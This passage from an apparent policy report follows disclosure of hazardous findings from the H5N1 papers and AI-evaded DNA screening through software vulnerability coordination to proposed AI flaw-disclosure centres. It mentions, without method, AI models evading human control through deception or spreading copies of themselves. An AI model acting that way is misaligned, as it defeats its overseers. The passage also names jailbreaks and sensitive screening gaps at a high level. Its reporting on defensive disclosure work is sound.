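The change was due partly to new information. Collins (2012) reported in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the board had considered clarifications in the papers, advice from influenza experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Fouchier had explained, for example, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*,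 that he thought members also had a better understanding of the public health benefits.

The board said the additional information had changed its "risk-benefit calculation", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Most members believed that nobody could misuse the findings in the near term, but the six dissenters disagreed, CTV News reports. The board still had concerns about misuse and warned that a paper explaining how to make an H5N1 virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air might need different treatment.

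The lack of a channel probably affected the decision too, because withholding the methods from a potential attacker also meant withholding them from a health laboratory in Indonesia or Vietnam. Restriction would therefore hurt defenders, which made it look worse than it would have with a working channel. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April.

The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science* in the United States, even though the journal planned to publish it openly. European Union law requires a licence to export technology related to certain dangerous viruses, with exemptions for basic research and information already in the public domain. Dutch officials decided that neither exemption covered the paper.

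Fouchier applied under protest and received a licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's employer challenged the licence requirement, but a Dutch court upheld it in 2013 and interpreted the basic-research exemption narrowly. An appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, so the courts never settled whether a government could require such a licence.

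The two governments had different powers over the same research. The United States could advise the journals and put conditions on future grants, while Dutch officials claimed the power to stop a paper from leaving the country. An international coordinator for sharing knowledge about AI attacks could face the same problem, because a person who finds an attack may lawfully send a working example to a company at home but might need a licence to send it to one abroad.

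### US policy moves from papers to experiments

By the time the NSABB received the two papers, the teams had already created the viruses and written up the methods. To catch risky work earlier, the government issued a policy on 29 March 2012, as the board met, requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The agencies had to look for "dual-use research of concern", meaning biological research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. An agency that found such research had to work with the scientists on a plan to reduce the risk. If that failed, the agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the work where the law allowed, or stop funding it.

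In 2014 the government gave universities a larger part in the process. Institutions that received federal money for life-sciences research had to identify work of concern and help draw up the plans, including for covered projects with private funding. The NIH had extended the reach of a grant condition in much the same way with recombinant DNA.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals likely to create or use more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. The department sent only a handful of projects through this review in its first years. Critics thought the department's criteria for review were too narrow and that it disclosed too little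 about its decisions.

The Biden administration combined and broadened these policies in May 2024, with the changes due to take effect a year later. According to guidance from UMBC, a university in Maryland, scientists must assess a project when they propose it and throughout its life. If they think it may fall into one of the policy's two risk categories, they must promptly notify the university's biosafety office and any federal funder. University committees then review the project. Researchers therefore make much of the first judgement. They know the work best, but they may lose time or money if they report it.

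On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order covered work that could make a pathogen significantly more harmful. He also told agencies to suspend funding for such work in the United States until the White House produced a new policy.

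The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Universities therefore had to apply the 2024 categories alongside a funding suspension whose scope depended on how each agency read the order.

The order would also make the rules harsher by adding grant terms under which an institution could lose eligibility for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years after a violation. Officials also had to plan for research that received no federal money and propose legislation if they lacked the authority to control it. Congress had failed to close that gap in authority in the 1970s.

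All these policies mainly govern whether and how scientists conduct an experiment. They offer less help to someone who already has a hazardous result and wants to share it safely. In October 2025 RAND, a research organisation, warned that institutions still lacked clear guidance on disclosing such findings.

### Managed access to the DNA-screening data

Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for sequences from dangerous organisms. Most of this screening began voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* traces concern about such requests partly to 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common checks. In 2024 the US government moved towards binding rules by telling researchers with federal grants to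 buy only from suppliers that screened. Trump's May 2025 executive order called for a revised version with stronger enforcement. According to James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience, officials were still rewriting it in the autumn.

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper showing that the screening software could miss dangerous proteins redesigned by AI tools. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, had told the suppliers' consortium about theproblem and the available fixes in July 2024. They then had to decide how much to tell everyone else. Full details would help other scientists check the results and build better software, but could also help someone evade screening.

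Bruce Wittmann, a coauthor, said in a Microsoft podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within about two weeks. He and his coauthors then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to publish and how. Advisers gave them conflicting recommendations, and reviewers for *Science* asked for some of the details they had withheld.

The authors asked what harm someone could do with each piece of material, and whether releasing it would add much to what was already public. This helped them restore much of what they had left out of a December 2024 preprint. They gave the rest to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which stores it and handles requests. IBBIS is a non-profit that began work in February 2024. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that its founders wanted a permanent home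 for an international screening system and the experts who had developed it.

Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author of the paper, described three tiers of restricted material:

- The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, which would save a malicious person the work of setting up the tools to generate them.
- The second adds a record of whether the screening software flagged each sequence, so a reader would know which ones it missed.
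- The third contains the code for the whole process, which other researchers may need to reproduce the results or build stronger screening.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request, according to Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, in the company's *When AI Meets Biology*. Before they receive anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material and includes non-disclosure terms.

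Alexanian said that IBBIS borrowed its approach from the checks that DNA suppliers make on customers. Reviewers assume that most applicants should get access and look for specific reasons to exclude someone. Applicants who don't belong to a recognised institution can explain why. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can reply if the reasons seem wrong.

The arrangement allows IBBIS to lift the restrictions on material once the risk has fallen. That might happen after better screening makes the old sequences useless to an attacker, or after similar information becomes public elsewhere. Horvitz gives no timetable or test for this decision. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation will take over the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the scheme would not depend on annual fundraising.

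IBBIS could create this channel more easily than the US government could have in 2012. The researchers wanted to hand over their material, so nobody needed a legal power to seize or classify it. A private organisation could also consider applicants from any country without requiring a US security clearance. *Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

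The favourable accounts of the scheme come from people who helped design it, and Alexanian herself called it a pilot. She wanted to hear from people who failed to get access, because a process can satisfy its organisers and still exclude legitimate researchers. The non-disclosure agreement gives IBBIS grounds to act against someone who leaks the data, but it cannot retrieve copies once they have spread.

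A trusted research environment, where researchers analyse data on controlled computers and staff check the results before releasing them, would reduce that danger. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes using such environments for biological data that could train hazardous AI models, with stricter controls for more dangerous data. This gives the data's owner more control than handing out copies, but it requires money, secure computers and staff who understand the research.

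Defenders can sometimes use dangerous information without seeing it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a free screening system that compares a customer's DNA order with a database of hazardous sequences while both remain encrypted. The supplier learns whether the order needs attention but cannot read the database to find sequences to exploit. This may be enough for a company that only needs to block known threats, but a researcher investigating why the screening missed something would still need the underlying data.

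People who find future flaws in screening software will also need a regular way to report them to those who can fix them. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of biosecurity organisations founded in 2024, has taken on some of this work. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi point out in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a weakness often affects several tools at once, like a transferable flaw in AI models, because the tools' developers rely on the same public data and understanding of biology.

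## Software vulnerabilities, from voluntary coordination to legal duty

Software engineers began coordinating disclosure long before biologists did, and they handle far more cases. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. The vendor is the company or project that makes the product and can usually repair it. For more than thirty years, most vendors had no legal duty to accept a report, fix a flaw or tell an authority that attackers were using it. In September 2026 the European Union (EU) began requiring vendors to tell an authority when attackers are using a flaw in a product sold in its market.

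### From one emergency team to an international forum

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. By a rough estimate, it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they had no agreed way to tell everyone else. Some administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them, so they could not receive the emails explaining the fix.

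Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency paid for a permanent contact point at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Anyone could call it about an attack or a flaw, and its staff would pass the report to the vendor, though they had no power to make the vendor respond.

Other governments, universities and companies set up their own incident response teams. When another worm attacked computers at NASA and the Department of Energy in October 1989, the teams struggled to work together across time zones, languages and procedures. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has members in about a hundred countries. Existing members must sponsor each new team, so members have some reason to trust an unfamiliar member that contacts them in an emergency.

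FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how far recipients may share information. Recipients may not share information marked red with anyone else, but they may share information marked green within their professional community. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them risks losing other teams' trust and may receive less information from them afterwards.

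### A shared catalogue and common standards

By the late 1990s several organisations kept lists of vulnerabilities, but each used its own names, so a company with two security products could not easily tell whether both were warning about the same flaw. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw one identifier. MITRE later let vendors and other organisations assign identifiers, and more than 400 now do so. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* that requesting a CVE entry is still voluntary and unpaid.

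Even after flaws had common names, researchers and vendors still disagreed about when to publish them and what vendors owed the people who reported them. CERT/CC at first generally waited for vendors to produce a patch, and some took months or years. Frustrated researchers published full details on open mailing lists, which forced vendors to act but also informed attackers. In 2002 two security specialists proposed a standard procedure for disclosing flaws to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. They withdrew it after members objected that the task force should not regulate how people behave.

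The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) eventually published standards for handling vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 30111, published in 2013, covers how a vendor investigates and repairs a flaw internally. ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014, covers how a vendor deals with outsiders, including how to receive reports and what to put in a public advisory. A 2022 document covers flaws that affect several vendors. Companies could point to an agreed procedure, and customers could ask for it in contracts, but a vendor could still ignore the standards without penalty.

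### How a coordinator handles a flaw in several products

One flaw can affect many vendors when they use the same code or follow the same faulty design. The person who finds it may know of only two or three. A coordinator such as CERT/CC checks the report, works out who else may have the flaw and finds a security contact at each company. It then tells the vendors together and gives them a shared place to discuss repairs. They agree on a publication date so that one company's patch does not reveal the flaw while the others are still working on theirs. On that date the vendors release their patches and the coordinator publishes an advisory with the CVE identifier.

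In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It affected products from dozens of vendors. Engineers from several of them met at Microsoft's headquarters in March and released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for another month, to give users time to install the patches. One of them publicly guessed the flaw correctly 13 days after the release. The vendors had kept the flaw secret for more than three months, but anyone could examine the patches once they were public.

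Coordination went less well for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about them in mid-2017, and the companies planned to publish in January 2018. The news came out six days early, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system. Smaller cloud companies and CERT/CC had received no warning. CERT/CC first advised users to replace their processors, but soon changed its advice to installing updates. Intel had told some large customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government.

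Telling fewer people about a flaw makes a leak less likely, but the vendors in the Spectre case chose recipients from among their own commercial partners. An independent coordinator can at least choose them based on who needs to act. Coordination would be harder for AI in one respect. Bieringer and colleagues argue that CVE suits software that outsiders can inspect, whereas AI companies often keep their models and data confidential, so a third party may be unable to reproduce a reported flaw.

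### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

A vendor pays for a patch, while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack, so the vendor may prefer to wait. A publication deadline makes waiting less attractive because customers will learn of the flaw on a known date, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It can publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair is unusually difficult.

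In 2014, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, began giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. It allows 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready, but only seven days in total if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Since 2021, when a vendor has released a patch on time, the team has usually waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. In 2025 it began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. The announcement contains no technical details, but companies that build on the product know to expect a patch.

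*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence that disclosure affects vendors. It compares how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public, using records from CERT/CC and a commercial database. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not published. The data come from the early 2000s. They measure the effect of publication itself, so they support deadlines only indirectly.

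According to Project Zero's own, more recent figures, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. They fixed 93% of the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021. Google had no comparison group without a deadline, however, so vendors may have improved for other reasons, such as better tools for distributing updates. The figures do show that large vendors can usually meet a 90-day limit.

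Publication can also do harm. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on decoy computers and found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw. Attackers could learn about the flaw from the patch and exploit it against people who had not yet installed the patch. A deadline is therefore most useful when the vendor can fix the flaw and users will receive the fix quickly. Publishing details of a flaw in an open-weight AI model on day 90 could help attackers without protecting most users.

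### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Deadlines depend on a finder or coordinator who already knows about the flaw, so they do nothing when a vendor discovers an attack on its own product and keeps quiet. In 2022, an EU directive addressed the lack of official coordinators by requiring each member state to name a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to coordinate disclosure. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 then placed duties on manufacturers of hardware and software.

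Manufacturers must report when attackers exploit a vulnerability in one of their products and when a severe incident affects a product's security, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into its updates. They do not have to report a newly discovered flaw if there is no evidence that anyone has exploited it maliciously, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains. The Act's preamble also exempts flaws found through good-faith testing.

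The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a single website for reports. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer has to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the event;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with an initial assessment; and
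- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or, for a severe incident, within a month of the second notification.

The manufacturer reports to the CSIRT of the EU country where it makes most of its product security decisions, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. If a company has no EU establishment, the country it reports in depends on where its representative, importer, distributor or users are, so an American or Japanese manufacturer cannot avoid the duty by staying outside Europe.

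The EU's Cyber Resilience Act keeps a form of embargo within a mandatory reporting system. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets the CSIRT that first receives a report delay forwarding it for as long as strictly necessary, for instance while vendors coordinate a repair. More detailed rules on such delays followed in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary. In rarer cases, such as when wider sharing would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA initially receives only general information.

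Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are not fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and organisations that support open-source software are exempt from all fines. Sending a report does not by itself increase the sender's legal liability, which partly addresses the worry that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to punishment. However, a report may still lead a regulator to discover another violation.

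From December 2027 manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. If they find a flaw in a third-party component, they will have to tell its maintainers and share the fix if they have written one. The law makes much of what the ISO standards recommend mandatory. It does less for researchers who find flaws, since governments need only aim to address their legal risks, and the Act encourages but does not require governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them.

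The 24-hour rule was controversial before it became law. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), security experts warned that dozens of agencies would hold current knowledge of unpatched flaws. Intelligence services might exploit the flaws, or criminals might steal the reports. The signatories asked for an explicit ban on offensive use and wanted companies to report only after a fix was public. EFF, a digital rights group that signed the letter, feared that governments would add the flaws to their arsenals.

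Legislators accepted the experts' request to exempt good-faith research but kept the 24-hour deadline. The final reporting articles require secure handling and confidentiality but do not explicitly ban using a reported flaw for surveillance or attack. The risk is somewhat smaller than the letter suggests, because the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, and the first warning need not explain how the flaw works. But a warning could still alert other attackers to the flaw, and a skilled reader can sometimes rediscover a flaw from a brief description. The Commission must assess by September 2028 how well the platform works and how delays have affected it. Until then, there is little basis for judging whether faster reports have protected users.

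### China's rules of 2021

China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2021, go further than the European duty because they also cover vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. A company that provides hardware or software in China must report any vulnerability in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must include the affected versions, the technical characteristics of the flaw and the harm it could do.

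The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix. Researchers may not release tools designed to exploit the flaw, or share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's vendor. A Chinese researcher can therefore tell an American company about a flaw in its own product, but cannot lawfully send the same report to CERT/CC for distribution to other affected vendors.

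Some of this resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, and officials can use early reports to protect Chinese networks. The concern is that intelligence agencies will learn of flaws before they are repaired and use them abroad. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how reports go from the ministry's database to China's national emergency response team, which shares information with partners including the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency.

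Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* says that hackers based in China used more previously unknown flaws in the year after the rules began, and that the rules were a likely reason. This is weak evidence on its own, since the rise could have other causes and Microsoft sees only some attacks. More direct evidence of a conflict of interest dates from before 2021. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found in 2017 that a national vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security was slow to publish serious flaws, including some that Chinese hackers were using. In March 2018 the company reported that the database's operators had changed the publication dates of nearly all the delayed entries it had identified.

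The government has shown that it expects companies to report vulnerabilities early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of open-source software, to the foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months for not promptly telling the ministry as well. The evidence establishes that intelligence officers have a way to get reports filed under the rules and that companies have reason to file them, but it does not connect any of those reports to a particular attack.

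### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process in the United States

Some US government agencies want to repair software flaws, and others want to use them. The government settles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which applies to previously unknown flaws that its agencies discover or buy. Under a charter published in November 2017, an agency submits the flaw to a board with representatives from about ten departments and agencies. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence, then decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for a time.

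The charter favours disclosure, but the NSA acts as the board's secretariat and is also one of the main users of such flaws. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit.

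The NSA stated in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say how long it had used them first. A later government report put the number disclosed in 2023 at 39, including ten reviewed in earlier years. The report omits how many flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the disclosure rate.

People who defend keeping some flaws secret argue that rivals rarely find the same ones. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of about 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of them within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the figure at 15% to 20% for a larger set of publicly reported flaws, mostly in browsers and phones. The first collection is closer to what an intelligence agency would hold, but its owners probably chose flaws that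 were hard to find.

Flaws that governments keep secret can also be stolen. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. After hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May other attackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that spread to about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. Many victims had not installed the patch, so earlier disclosure might not have protected all of them, but it would have given them years to install it instead of weeks.

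The equities process manages the conflict between repairing flaws and exploiting them by having one board represent both interests. People outside government who find flaws still have to trust a decision they cannot see.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments can also obstruct disclosure without intending to. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty states, including the United States and most EU members, to apply similar export controls to weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members extended the controls to systems for creating and operating "intrusion software", which they defined as programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or change how it runs. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

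The controls also covered technology for developing such software. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign vendor often has to include this kind of information to show how an attack would work. Read literally, the controls would have required an export licence for some ordinary reports, and perhaps for a conversation between employees of the same company in different countries. Because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a 2015 hacking contest in Japan where researchers were to demonstrate flaws for vendors to fix.

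The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. It did not adopt the proposal, and American officials reopened negotiations on the international text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyberattack. They defined disclosure to include reports to organisations that coordinate a repair as well as to those that make it. The United States applied the amended controls in 2022.

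Few security researchers had helped write the original wording, and correcting it took four years. The exemption is a useful model for any future export control on attacks against AI systems, but those drafting the control would need to include coordinators from the start. Otherwise, people who discover attacks could face the same licensing problem that Ron Fouchier had with his influenza paper.

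### CVE's dependence on one government contract

By 2025 security products and government agencies around the world relied on CVE identifiers, but the programme still depended on one contract between MITRE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but add no new entries after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). A MITRE vice president expected a lapse to damage national databases, security tools and the response to attacks.

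CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. The expiring contract was worth $57.8 million, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA later said that the problem was contract administration, not funding, and that it had resolved the issue before any lapse. If so, the episode is even more troubling, because an administrative delay in one agency was enough to threaten a service that other countries did not help fund.

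Alternatives appeared almost at once. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports that a member of the programme's board announced a non-profit to take over the work, while Luxembourg's incident response centre launched a decentralised system of identifiers. In Singapore, RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025) warned against global dependence on a single registry. Several registries would make a complete shutdown less likely, but they would bring back the confusion CVE was created to end if they gave the same flaw different names.

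CISA still funds the CVE programme and MITRE still runs it. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reported in early 2026 that the two had renegotiated the contract to remove its approaching expiry date. Her unnamed sources said the money appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Minutes of a January 2026 board meeting, quoted on longform.social, record an assurance that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Another missed renewal is now less likely, but the programme still depends on a single government.

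In June 2026, some members of Congress were planning to write CISA's role in the CVE program into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). CISA saw value in the idea but cautioned against rigid rules because it wanted room to adapt as AI and international partners changed the system (Government Executive, *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). That September, it published a framework for improving the quality of CVE entries as their number rose (Mascellino, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, 2026).

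## Proposals for a body that receives reports of AI flaws

Two groups of researchers have designed bodies that would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse inside the US government for warnings about dangerous capabilities of AI models. Shayne Longpre of MIT and various coauthors proposed a disclosure centre that would pass outsiders' reports of any AI flaw to every affected developer. Their latest paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presents a working version of the reporting form.

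### A government clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of a dual-use capability from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It covers capabilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Many of the 66 experts they interviewed thought such definitions were too vague. A company that is unsure what a definition covers may report too much to avoid liability, or too little for fear that the law will not protect reports outside it.

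The finders in this design are developers' own testers, evaluators hired by developers, independent researchers and government testers. They would report flaws to both the developer and the coordinator. The coordinator's staff would identify the kind of danger each report describes and send the report to the agency that leads on that danger, such as the health department for biological weapons or CISA for cyberattacks. Each lead agency would run a working group of defenders, including other agencies, AI companies and specialist businesses such as DNA suppliers. The coordinator would handle dangers that no agency covers itself, such as a model that can spread copies of itself. A threat of hundreds of deaths would go to the President and the National Security Council.

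O'Brien and colleagues also want everyone to rank reports on the same scale. They prefer one like CISA's scale for software flaws, which assigns each flaw a decision, such as "track" or "act", instead of a score out of ten. People would still have to agree on numerical thresholds for risk, since one official might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths and another only if it could cause a thousand.

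The proposal names four possible homes for the coordinator without choosing between them:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department already received companies' reports under the 2023 order.
- The US AI Safety Institute, also in the Commerce Department, had staff who understood AI safety. It was not a regulator, so companies might have been less afraid to talk to it.
- CISA had experience of sharing information about cyber threats with both agencies and companies.
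- An Energy Department office for emerging technologies had access to the national laboratories and their classified test facilities.

O'Brien and colleagues asked Congress to choose the coordinator, require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous capabilities, and protect companies and whistleblowers that report them. They also asked it to fund model testing by the AI Safety Institute, so that the government would not have to rely on what companies tell it. They preferred legislation because the 2023 executive order rested on a power that the government had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and a court might have rejected its use for permanent reporting. The order also depended on the president's support, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

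They estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Most reports would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. The estimate is low because the office's scope is narrow, which is one reason they preferred this office to an ISAC covering every kind of AI risk. An office that also accepted jailbreaks from the public would probably need more staff.

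Companies may not report flaws even when the law requires it, because they worry that officials will leak trade secrets or that a report will bring a penalty. The proposal would therefore exclude a model's architecture, training data and training methods from reports, and exempt other trade secrets from freedom of information requests. If Congress passed no law, the office could sign agreements with companies to limit how officials use the information and set out what would happen after a leak.

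### The two worked examples and what carries over to attacks

In the proposal's first hypothetical case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in the computers that run critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA's staff confirm the result and alert the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in power systems and other infrastructure so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile state develops a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

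In the second case, academic biologists test a virus-design tool before its release and find that it can produce workable designs for dangerous viruses, which DNA suppliers' screening might miss. They tell the company, which must tell the coordinator. If the company does not, the biologists can do so themselves. The working group on biological weapons confirms the finding in a government laboratory. It asks the company to restrict access to the tool and works with DNA suppliers on screening that does not depend on a sequence's resemblance to known threats. The group may have only six to twelve months before many others can build a similar tool.

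O'Brien and colleagues wrote both cases to show how the system should work, so the good outcomes are not evidence that it would. The cases do show that early warning helps defenders only if malicious people do not yet know about the capability or cannot get access to a model that has it. In both cases, the finders discover the danger before release, when the developer still controls access.

An attack on a public AI system differs from a dangerous capability because anyone can already use the model. A coordinator then has to rely on keeping the method secret, and a single leak can end the defenders' advantage. Agencies can strengthen power stations and laboratories against a dangerous capability, but the developer is the main defender against an attack on its model, because only the developer can retrain it or change the filters on its servers.

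The roles, the common scale and the legal protections would still be useful for reports of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of report overlap, since a person may need a jailbreak to reveal a dangerous capability. They suggest that developers accept both through one channel and have staff separate them afterwards. A report of a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon would then go to both the engineers who can block the jailbreak and the agency that prepares for such weapons.

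### Safe harbours and a disclosure centre for outside researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second design, in which AI companies make two voluntary commitments to researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action if the researcher followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing the accounts of people doing such research. Without it, a company could still end a study without suing anyone, by cutting off access to the model.

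The most important condition is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher who embarrassed either company had to trust it to be fair. Longpre and his coauthors wanted the companies to stop being the sole judges.

A company's promise cannot protect researchers from every legal risk. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act, though how the law applies to AI is uncertain. Checking whether a dangerous answer is correct can also be a crime, for instance if it requires making an illegal substance. Only the government can remove those risks. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* nevertheless reports that participants in the 2022 Georgetown and Stanford workshop saw no need at that time to change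 anti-hacking laws to address attacks on AI.

In 2025 Longpre's group proposed a wider system for reporting flaws that outsiders find. Its broad definition of a flaw includes any behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a disclosure centre could support such reporting. Researchers would follow agreed rules and use a standard form, and the centre would tag each report. Organisations would subscribe to the tags they needed. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about a version of its Llama model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about effects on cybersecurity.

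With tags, a finder would not have to work out who was affected, and one report of a transferable flaw could reach every developer on the same day. But the warnings would reach only organisations that know about the centre and subscribe. The centre would also have to vet its subscribers, or an attacker could sign up too.

### What researchers have tested and built

An early trial of coordinated flaw disclosure took place in 2024 at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed this framework as a counterpart to the disclosure procedure for software. Participants received a document stating what a model was for and which problems were in scope. Their reports had to include statistical evidence, because a single bad answer may be chance. An independent panel settled disputes. According to Longpre and colleagues, the event showed that structured testing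 by outsiders is feasible at scale. But the organisers had agreed the rules and scope beforehand, and a researcher who finds an unexpected flaw cannot count on that.

To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting forms and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and three allowed anonymous reports. Eight of the organisations had some process for sharing reports with others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors, even when a flaw probably affected the competitors too. Researchers who had found flaws in several companies' models had asked the group where to send them, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms.

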